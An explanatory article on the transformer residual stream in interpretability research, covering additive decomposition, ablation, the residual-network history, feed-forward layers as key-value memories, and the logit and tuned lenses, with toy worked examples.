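# The residual stream as a shared communication channel in transformer interpretability

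## What the residual stream is

The residual stream is a vector, or list of numbers, that a transformer keeps for each token of its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all of today's language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to this vector. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, often describe the stream as a shared communication channel because one part of the network can write a result to it and another part, perhaps many layers later, can read that result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this description its usual form.

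### The forward pass

A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-2 or its successors, takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. One run of this calculation is called a forward pass. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide the forward pass into three phases: an embedding turns tokens into vectors, a stack of layers transforms those vectors, and an unembedding turns the final vector into probabilities.

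The embedding is a lookup table with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model retrieves one for each token of the input. These vectors have 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Models with rotary embeddings, such as Pythia, encode position later, in the attention calculation.

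Then come the layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part.

Only attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head multiplies the vector there by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by a second matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that key's position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to bring it back to full length. (Elhage and colleagues regroup these matrices into two circuits, one for where a head attends and one for what it copies.) Standard presentations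 join the heads' weighted averages end to end and multiply the whole by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results, so a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this output as a sum too, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input with one fixed vector, applies the nonlinear function, and multiplies a second fixed vector by the result.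 The output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

Modern models normalize the vector before each attention and feed-forward component, rescaling it to a standard size with some learned adjustments. This applies only to the copy that goes into the component, and the original continues without being rescaled. The model normalizes once more after the last layer.

The last step is the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its vector with the final vector at the last position. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the forward pass again.

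### One long sum

The word "residual" refers to how a layer's output rejoins the main calculation. The output does not replace the vector that went in. The model adds the two together. If x_l is the vector at some position on arrival at layer l, a_l the attention output there and m_l the feed-forward output, then

x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l

The feed-forward part sees x_l + a_l, because attention comes first. A few models, PaLM among them, feed x_l to both parts at once, as Liang and colleagues note, but the equation keeps its form. Since x_l is itself the result of the same kind of addition one layer down, one can substitute repeatedly until only the embedding x_0 is left. After n layers, numbered from 0:

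x_n = x_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_{n−1} + m_{n−1})

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation and call the additive form central to mechanistic interpretability. It is central because, ignoring normalization, it lets us write each logit as a sum of contributions, one from each component. This works because multiplying a sum by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the same result as multiplying each term by W_U and then adding. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in their course notes *Formulation*, describe this step as moving W_U inside the sum.

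A toy model with two-dimensional vectors and no normalization illustrates this. The current token's embedding is (1, 0). A single attention head adds (0, 2), and a feed-forward layer then adds (−1, 1), for a total of (0, 3). The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0).

| Source | Vector added | Share of A's logit | Share of B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
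| Attention head | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Softmax turns logits of 3 and 0 into probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Direct logit attribution multiplies a single component's output by the unembedding to get that component's direct share of each logit.

The feed-forward row shows a contribution of zero to A's logit, yet without that layer A's probability would be 88%, because the layer affects the prediction only by lowering B's logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so attributing the difference between two candidate tokens' logits is usually more informative than attributing one token's logit.

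The same row shows that addition can erase information. The embedding put a 1 in the first coordinate and the feed-forward layer added −1, so the first coordinate is 0 for any component that reads it afterwards. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for building transformers by hand, uses the same method to replace x with f(x), with a layer that outputs f(x) − x. The additive structure therefore doesn't guarantee that information survives from layer to layer, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a guarantee. Elhage and colleagues write, more carefully, that information persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

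### Directions, subspaces and ablation

Research on the residual stream often uses three terms from linear algebra. A direction is a line through the origin, specified by a vector of length one, and the dot product of the stream with that vector measures how much of the stream lies along the line. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span. A GPT-2 head maps the stream's 768 numbers to 64 and then back to 768, so the combined matrix has rank at most 64, and the head's output always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace.

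A change of basis describes the same vectors with respect to different axes. If we rotate every vector in the toy model a quarter turn to the left, the embedding becomes (0, 1), the head's output (−2, 0), the feed-forward output (−1, −1), and the unembedding vectors (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The logits are still 3 and 0. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it together with all the matrices that read from or write to it doesn't change the model's behavior. So there is little reason to expect the 500th number in a GPT-2 vector to mean anything by itself. This argument doesn't apply to neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them individually.

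Ablation means removing a component's output, or a direction in the stream, to see what changes. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the stream that lies along it. To ablate a component, researchers can replace its output with zeros, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can push the network into states it never normally enters. They also describe replacing the output with its average over many inputs or with its value on another input.

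An ablation and a direct logit attribution can disagree because direct attribution counts only what a component contributes straight to the output, while an ablation also includes the contribution's effect on later components. Suppose the toy model's feed-forward layer has a single neuron, which takes the dot product of its input with (0, ½), sets negative results to zero, and adds that multiple of (−1, 1). In the original run, the neuron's input is (1, 2), so its activation is 1 and it adds (−1, 1). Subtracting the head's contribution in the table would lower A's logit by 2 and leave A ahead of B by 1 to 0. But when the head is ablated, the neuron's input becomes (1, 0), so its activation falls to zero and it adds nothing. The final vector is then (1, 0), and both logits are 1, so the model gives A and B equal probability.

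### From arithmetic to a communication channel

Yang and colleagues define the whole architecture, including the residual additions, without the idea of a channel. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) presents the residual stream as an alternative, mathematically equivalent view of a stack of layers. The explainer *J-Space* shows diagrams of the two views side by side and notes that the architecture is the same in both. Elhage and colleagues say they chose the word "channel" because the stream "doesn't do any processing itself" and all layers communicate through it. They add that most of their mathematical observations are not new, and that their contribution is applying this way of thinking to interpretability.

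Calling the residual stream a shared communication channel is a redescription of addition, so no experiment could refute it. It seems right to judge the description by whether it leads people to methods that work. Such methods rely on some or all of four properties of the stream.

*Additivity* means the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all earlier components' outputs. This holds by construction in any model that normalizes before its layers, as current models do.

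*Linear access* means that components read from the stream and write to it by multiplying vectors by fixed matrices. Nonlinear computation happens inside the component, between the read and the write. Normalization is the exception, because the factor by which it rescales a vector depends on the vector.

*Shared coordinates* is the claim that a direction means much the same at different layers. The architecture only partly supports this. A vector added at layer 3 is still a term in the sum at layer 20, in the same coordinates, but the layers in between may have cancelled it and written the same information along another direction. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* proposes to treat a direction as global even when it comes from the activations of one particular layer, which assumes shared coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) collects evidence against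 them. It cites reports that the directions for concepts rotate substantially between the point where they enter a network and the point where they leave, and it notes that one popular tool, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for every layer because the basis changes between layers. The quarter turn above was harmless because it rotated everything at once, but if the rotation changed from layer to layer, a direction found at layer 3 would be the wrong one to look for at layer 20.

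*Narrow subspaces* is the claim that components communicate through only a few of the stream's dimensions. A weak version follows from rank, because a low-rank head can only read from and write to a small subspace, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes. But the subspaces of different heads can still overlap. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 12 × 64 = 768 output dimensions in total, enough to fill the entire stream, and the model has eleven more layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared heads within a layer and found only weak signs that they read from distinct subspaces.

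In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied pairs of GPT-2 heads already known to work together and found that some of them communicate through just one or two dimensions. They found this for heads that influence a later head's queries or values, but not for heads that influence its keys.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tried deletion on a larger scale. Removing two well-chosen dimensions out of 4,096 from the stream of Pythia-6.9B destroyed 89.5% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence, whereas removing two random dimensions destroyed 0.2%. But the same deletion of chosen dimensions also raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the deletion damaged nearly everything the model does, including copying. The GPT-2 small result is better evidence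 that the chosen dimensions matter for copying in particular, because the deletion removed 92.3% of the copying ability and raised the loss by 1.6 nats, though that is still a large increase.

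## What residual networks and feed-forward layers had already shown

Image recognition researchers introduced residual connections in 2015 because very deep networks were hard to train. Over the next six years, researchers worked out much of the mathematics that Elhage and colleagues later applied to language models.

### Why networks began to add

In a conventional network, each layer replaces its input with something new. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers that can also copy their input forward. Their longer paper two months later, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), gives the formula

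y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

H(x) is the layer's new output, and T(x) is a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. Gate values near 0 let the old value through almost unchanged, while values near 1 replace it with the new one. The idea came from the LSTM, an older network for sequences that uses gates to preserve information over time.

At the end of the year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates and used y = x + F(x). They wanted to fix a problem in which adding layers made plain networks worse. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of its test images wrong, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. In principle, a deeper network can match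 a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input along unchanged. He and colleagues suspected that layers that do nothing are hard to learn. Adding a layer's input to its output makes this easy, because F only has to output zero. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely moved.

The first residual networks (ResNets) still applied a nonlinear function after each addition, so their state was not a plain sum. A follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), moved that function inside F. The state at any depth is then the input plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, the property called additivity above. He and colleagues also tried weakening the copied term by halving both x and F(x) at each of a network's 54 blocks, which leaves almost nothing of the original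 input by the end. The network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 6.61% to 12.35%.

ResNets, however, did not have linear access. In the 2016 design, a block normalizes the state and sets every negative entry to zero before its first matrix multiplication. The block therefore can't read those negative entries, and rotating the state would change what it reads. Elhage and colleagues point to this difference when they call the transformer's fully linear stream very unusual among neural networks.

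### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, asked what the additions imply about how a ResNet works. Take an input x and three blocks, which apply the functions f, g and h in turn, each adding its result to what it received. Substituting the first block's output into the second, and the second's into the third, gives

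x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) + h(x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)))

At each block, data can go through the function or around it, so a network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path bypasses every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths.

But the formula has only four terms, because the function h takes a sum as its input, and a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of its values on the parts. If every block multiplied its input by a matrix, the expression would split into eight terms, one per path. In a real ResNet, the paths are routes through a diagram, and the output doesn't split into a separate term for each one.

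Veit and colleagues tested this picture by deleting single blocks from trained networks. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified CIFAR-10 images. They deleted a block by passing its input along unchanged, which removes half of the paths. Almost no single deletion had a noticeable effect, except for deletions of the few blocks that shrink the image grid, which did modest damage. They also tested a 15-layer version of VGG, a standard image network without skip connections (the routes around each block). Deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance.

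They then deleted several blocks at once, and error rose smoothly with the number removed. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is an arithmetic slip). Error was then around 20%, about three times the intact network's 6% but far below the 90% expected from guessing. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised error smoothly, even though this put some later blocks ahead of earlier ones and created paths the network had never used in training.

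Veit and colleagues' last experiments tested which path lengths matter in training. More than 95% of the 2^54 paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. They measured the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, along randomly sampled paths of each length, and found that it shrank exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which keeps the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

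Veit and colleagues concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, but their deletion results may depend on the task. Srivastava and colleagues had already run a similar test on 50-layer highway networks, closing all the gates in one layer so that it only copied its input. Closing any one of layers 15 to 45 made almost no difference on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, closing any one of roughly the first 40 layers noticeably hurt performance.

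### One estimate, refined many times

The ensemble account doesn't explain why a block still works when the block before it is missing. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks improve that estimate rather than build new representations. If one block is missing, the next receives a slightly worse estimate than it otherwise would. This applies within a stage, which is a run of blocks that all work with vectors of the same size. The vector size changes between stages, and Greff and colleagues expect the features to change there too.

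They state the claim as an equation. Let a_i^k be the value of entry i after block k, and let A_i be the value the entry is converging to. Then the average of a_i^k − A_i over many inputs should be zero at every block. They checked this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer ResNet. The average difference was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and its spread narrowed from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the values.

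This is an early and strong form of the shared-coordinates claim, in which each entry of the vector keeps its meaning throughout a stage. The evidence for it is fairly weak. An entry could change its meaning completely and still keep the same average. If the target is the stage's own final value, the spread will also tend to narrow anyway, because fewer additions remain. The tolerance for reordering seems to me better support, because a block moved to a new place can only work if the vector there contains roughly the information the block uses.

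Iterative estimation also differs from the later idea of a channel. Greff and colleagues describe all the blocks in a stage as improving one shared estimate. Elhage and colleagues allow for that, but they also expect layers to send each other separate messages in different subspaces, and these messages need not be estimates of anything in the final output.

### Attention as a sum of paths

Veit's paths became actual terms in a sum when Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, applied the idea to transformers without feed-forward layers. Let X be a matrix with one row per token. A head's output is P X W, where P holds the attention weights and W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. P mixes information between positions, and W acts on each position's vector separately. For two layers with one head each, and ignoring normalization and constant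 terms, the output with skip connections is

X + P_1 X W_1 + P_2 X W_2 + P_2 P_1 X W_1 W_2

The four terms correspond to the paths around both heads, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. The expansion works because everything a head does after computing its attention weights is linear. The paths are still not fully independent, since the second head computes P_2 from a state that includes the first head's output.

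With H heads in each of L layers, there are (H + 1)^L paths. A network with GPT-2 small's twelve layers of twelve heads but no feed-forward layers would have about 23 trillion paths, and only 144 of them go through exactly one head.

Dong and colleagues used the expansion to show that, without skip connections, attention makes token vectors more alike because it repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average. They proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the differences between tokens shrink at a cubic rate. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token vectors quickly became nearly identical. Skip connections prevent this because one path always bypasses every head and preserves the original differences.

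They also trained six-layer models on three small tasks and tried to solve each task with paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 at memorizing random labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Longer paths did little better than guessing. These models are very small, so the result is weak evidence of how much a large language model relies on long paths.

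Elhage and colleagues call this paper the most striking precedent for their own mathematics, and say that it derives the same structure as their path expansion. The notation also overlaps, since Dong and colleagues already multiply each head's query and key matrices together, and its value and output matrices, forming the products later used to define the QK and OV circuits. They needed additivity and linear access to prove a theorem about whole networks, and did not use the individual terms to work out what particular heads do.

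### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an account of them that also relies on a sum. Leaving out constant terms, a layer's output is

FF(x) = f(x · k_1) v_1 + f(x · k_2) v_2 + … + f(x · k_m) v_m

Here f is the nonlinear function, the key k_i is the fixed vector that neuron i reads with, and the value v_i is the fixed vector that it writes. The neuron in the toy model above has the key (0, ½) and the value (−1, 1). Geva and colleagues credit earlier work with noticing that a feed-forward layer resembles a memory that looks up values by their keys, and they wanted to know what the memories contain.

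They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly about wording, while those in layers 10 to 16 were more often about meaning.

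This shows that the best matches for a key have something in common, but only one student labeled each key, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions in the same space. People may also find patterns in the top matches for many random directions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feed-forward layers are nearly as interpretable as networks trained specifically to split activations into interpretable features.

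To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector. For the toy neuron, this gives 0 for token A and −1 for token B, so A ranks higher. In the real model, they checked whether each value's top token was the next word in the text that best matched its key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One value in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, which was also the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that best matched its key.

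Applying the unembedding to a value from layer 3 assumes that the layer uses the same coordinates as the output, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. They suggest that the lower layers may work in a different space. Alternatively, lower neurons may write information for later components to use, in which case their values needn't correspond to words even if the coordinates are the same. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

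A layer's output is also hard to predict from its individual values. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. Geva and colleagues also decoded the running sum with the unembedding, and found that a feed-forward layer rarely replaced the current top token with its own. When the top token did change, the new one was usually the top token of neither the layer's output nor the earlier running sum.

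In a follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated each layer's output as an additive update to the model's distribution over words. They split these updates into the contributions of single value vectors, many of which promoted a recognizable concept. They then used these findings to control GPT-2's output, reducing its toxicity by almost 50%. This intervention is stronger evidence than the annotation because it changed what the model does. The paper came out a few months after the 2021 framework, but it continues the 2020 method, which needed additivity, linear access and, for the values, shared coordinates.

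### Can language models spare their layers?

Later researchers repeated the deletion experiments on language models. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Gromov and colleagues (2024) and Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some layers can be removed or shuffled without much loss of performance. Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model add much less to the stream than those in the first half, and that skipping them changes predictions less. They saw no sign that models use later layers to combine intermediate results when answering multi-step questions.

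Later layers might still be useful mainly for hard problems. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories in which the model has to name the relation between two people. The stories required combining two to ten relations, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one forward pass. They decoded the stream after each layer in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for the easy ones. The effect was clearer in models they had trained further on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve general language ability. Deleting a layer may therefore do little harm on average but still hurt performance on problems that need the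 depth.

Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, returned to the ensemble idea with an exact formula for the error. Once the final normalization factor is fixed, the logits are a sum of one contribution per layer, so each layer can be treated as a member of an ensemble whose predictions are averaged. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their predictions from their mean. Suppose the true value is 2 and two layers predict 1 and 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their mean is 3, and each prediction is 2 away from it, so the diversity is 2² = 4. The squared error of the mean is 5 − 4 = 1.

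An extra layer therefore helps only if it adds something different from the others. Kamigaito and colleagues also derive that returns diminish as layers are added, assuming that the layers' outputs are independent of one another given the right answer. This assumption fails in a transformer because each layer reads what earlier layers wrote. The analysis also treats every layer's output as a prediction of the next token, so a layer that writes something only for later layers to read would appear to predict poorly.

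## The logit lens: reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens is the best-known way to read a layer as a prediction of the next token. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, an August 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The method needs no training and only a few lines of code, and researchers still use it.

### Stopping the model early

A transformer normally applies its final normalization and its unembedding only after the last layer. The logit lens applies both to the stream x_l at an earlier layer l:

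LogitLens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

This is the distribution the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. In the toy model from the first section, which has no normalization, the stream goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2) to (0, 3). The lens gives token A a probability of 50% after the embedding, 88% after the attention head and 95% after the feed-forward layer.

For most of the post, nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so vectors at the input and output correspond to tokens in the same way. The input vector represents the current token, and the output vector represents the predicted next token. The lens tests whether the vectors in between also make sense when decoded with that matrix.

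### What GPT-2's layers predict

The logit lens post runs GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and shows the top guess at every position and every second layer. The guesses mostly move toward the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, later ones give words of the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and the guesses then improve further. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses include "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", some layers guess "oreceptor" before later ones settle on "oregressive", which matches the abstract. After "175", the early guess is "million" and the final one is a comma, although the abstract says "billion".

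A top guess hides near misses, so nostalgebraist also recorded how each layer ranked the token that the model finally chose. By the middle layers, this token was usually among the leading candidates. A third measure, the KL divergence, compares whole distributions. If p is the final distribution and q is a layer's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if q gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under p. By this measure too, the layers approached the final output smoothly, except for a sudden jump at the first layer.

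The technique had a precedent, which a LessWrong commenter later pointed out. In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues reported in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any of the model's hidden layers, although it had received only the last one in training. But BERT learns to fill in missing words, so recovering the input is close to what it is trained to do. GPT-2 has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one, and the logit lens offered a way to see in which layers that happens.

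### Where the input went

nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers that looked like the input and late layers that looked like the output. Instead, after a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token. GPT-2 seemed to discard its inputs at once.

That made it hard to see how the model could copy a rare word. One test passage explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then went on "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers. The lens reads only one position at a time, and only attention can bring the earlier "plasma" over to the position being read. The word could therefore arrive late even if the model had kept it at the earlier position all along.

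Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, helped find a problem with the measurement. KL divergence isn't a distance, since KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, and a large drop in divergence from the output doesn't mean the vector has moved equally far from the input. They suggested measuring from the input instead. The lens turns the raw embedding into a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token, so a layer's divergence from it is roughly −log q(input token), where q(input token) is the probability the layer still gives that token.

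In an addendum, nostalgebraist reported that the jump was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" was especially well preserved. Perhaps early layers keep rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not well preserved, which nostalgebraist took as evidence against this idea. A poor rank also doesn't show that the token is lost, since the stream may encode it along directions that contribute little to its logit. Another commenter proposed training a linear map to recover the input from each layer, which would test this more directly.

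### A model that would defeat the lens

nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the unembedding matrix, which normally receives only the last layer's output, can also interpret a vector from layer 20. Skip connections tend to keep all the layers in the same basis unless there is a reason to change it. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors many small changes over one large one. Roughly speaking, the penalty for a change of size 1 is 1² = 1 if a single layer makes it, but the total penalty for ten changes of 0.1 is only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

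These reasons to expect a stable basis don't guarantee one. The post describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotations lose no information and later layers can compensate for them, so the output stays the same, but the unembedding matrix no longer converts the intermediate vectors into meaningful predictions.

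In the toy model, suppose the stream after the attention head were rotated 90 degrees clockwise, from (1, 2) to (2, −1), and the feed-forward layer rotated it back before its usual computation. The model would still give A a final probability of 95%, but the lens, applied to (2, −1), would give B 73%.

The rotating model is still fully additive, because a residual layer can rotate its input by adding the rotated vector minus the original. The lens fails on this model, so it needs shared coordinates as well as additivity. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a related objection to defenses of the logit lens that appeal to the stream's linearity. It argues that additive updates are interesting but much weaker than linearity, although treating them as if they generalized does seem to work in some cases. The lens uses one of the other two properties, linear access, only at the unembedding.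 It doesn't need the other, narrow subspaces, because it decodes the whole vector at once.

The lens didn't depend on the 2021 framework, which came out more than a year later. The post describes residual networks, activations and guesses that the layers refine, but not components that read from or write to a channel. The lens decodes the running total, whereas the framework treats the separate outputs in that total as more fundamental.

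### Models the lens can't read

The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and got little useful output. Running the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding helped somewhat. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that even with this change, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

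The logit lens also worked poorly on other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The input's sudden disappearance in GPT-2 is therefore not general to language models. All these models have skip connections, so skip connections can't guarantee that the lens will produce readable predictions from intermediate layers.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased, systematically giving some tokens more probability than the final output does. If a layer gave a word 10% on average and the final output gave it 1%, one could predict before seeing any text that the word's probability would probably fall. To measure the bias, they averaged the lens's distributions over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of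 GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. nostalgebraist had described the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, so biased readings can't be beliefs that respond to new evidence.

Part of the bias has a simple explanation. If F_k(x_k) is what layer k adds to the stream, the model's exact logits are

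W_U norm(x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) + … )

and the lens sets everything after x_l to zero. But the later layers may add much the same vector on every input. The model can come to rely on this constant, and leaving it out gives the unembedding a kind of vector it never normally receives.

The other explanation, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, is that layers may represent the same feature differently. As evidence, they compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how much each entry of the stream varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, two entries with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. With those two removed, the matrices grew steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. This evidence is indirect, because covariance would also change if later layers only added new information and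 every direction kept its meaning.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned translation at each layer:

TunedLens(x_l) = LogitLens(A_l x_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the constant that later layers usually add, and the matrix A_l maps the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, says the translation is necessary because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". In the altered toy model, an A_l that rotates vectors a quarter turn to the left maps (2, −1) back to (1, 2), and the reading for A returns to 88%.

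Belrose and colleagues train each translator to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, a translator can't lower its loss by predicting the next token better than the model does. The model's weights stay fixed, including the unembedding. For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million, entries, while a separate unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Translators start as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, and a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

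Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had much lower bias and perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, and a perplexity of 100 is as bad as guessing evenly among 100 tokens. With BLOOM, the tuned lens did better whether or not both methods kept the model's last layer.

The drift seems to be gradual. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, and the loss was smaller where the covariance matrices were more similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Translators also transferred between models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by further training LLaMA 13B, and translators trained on LLaMA did nearly as well on it as translators trained on Vicuna itself. This suggests that the further training mostly preserved the coordinates. When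 Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer deletions of Veit and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, only the first of the 32 layers proved crucial, and deleting any other layer made an almost imperceptible difference.

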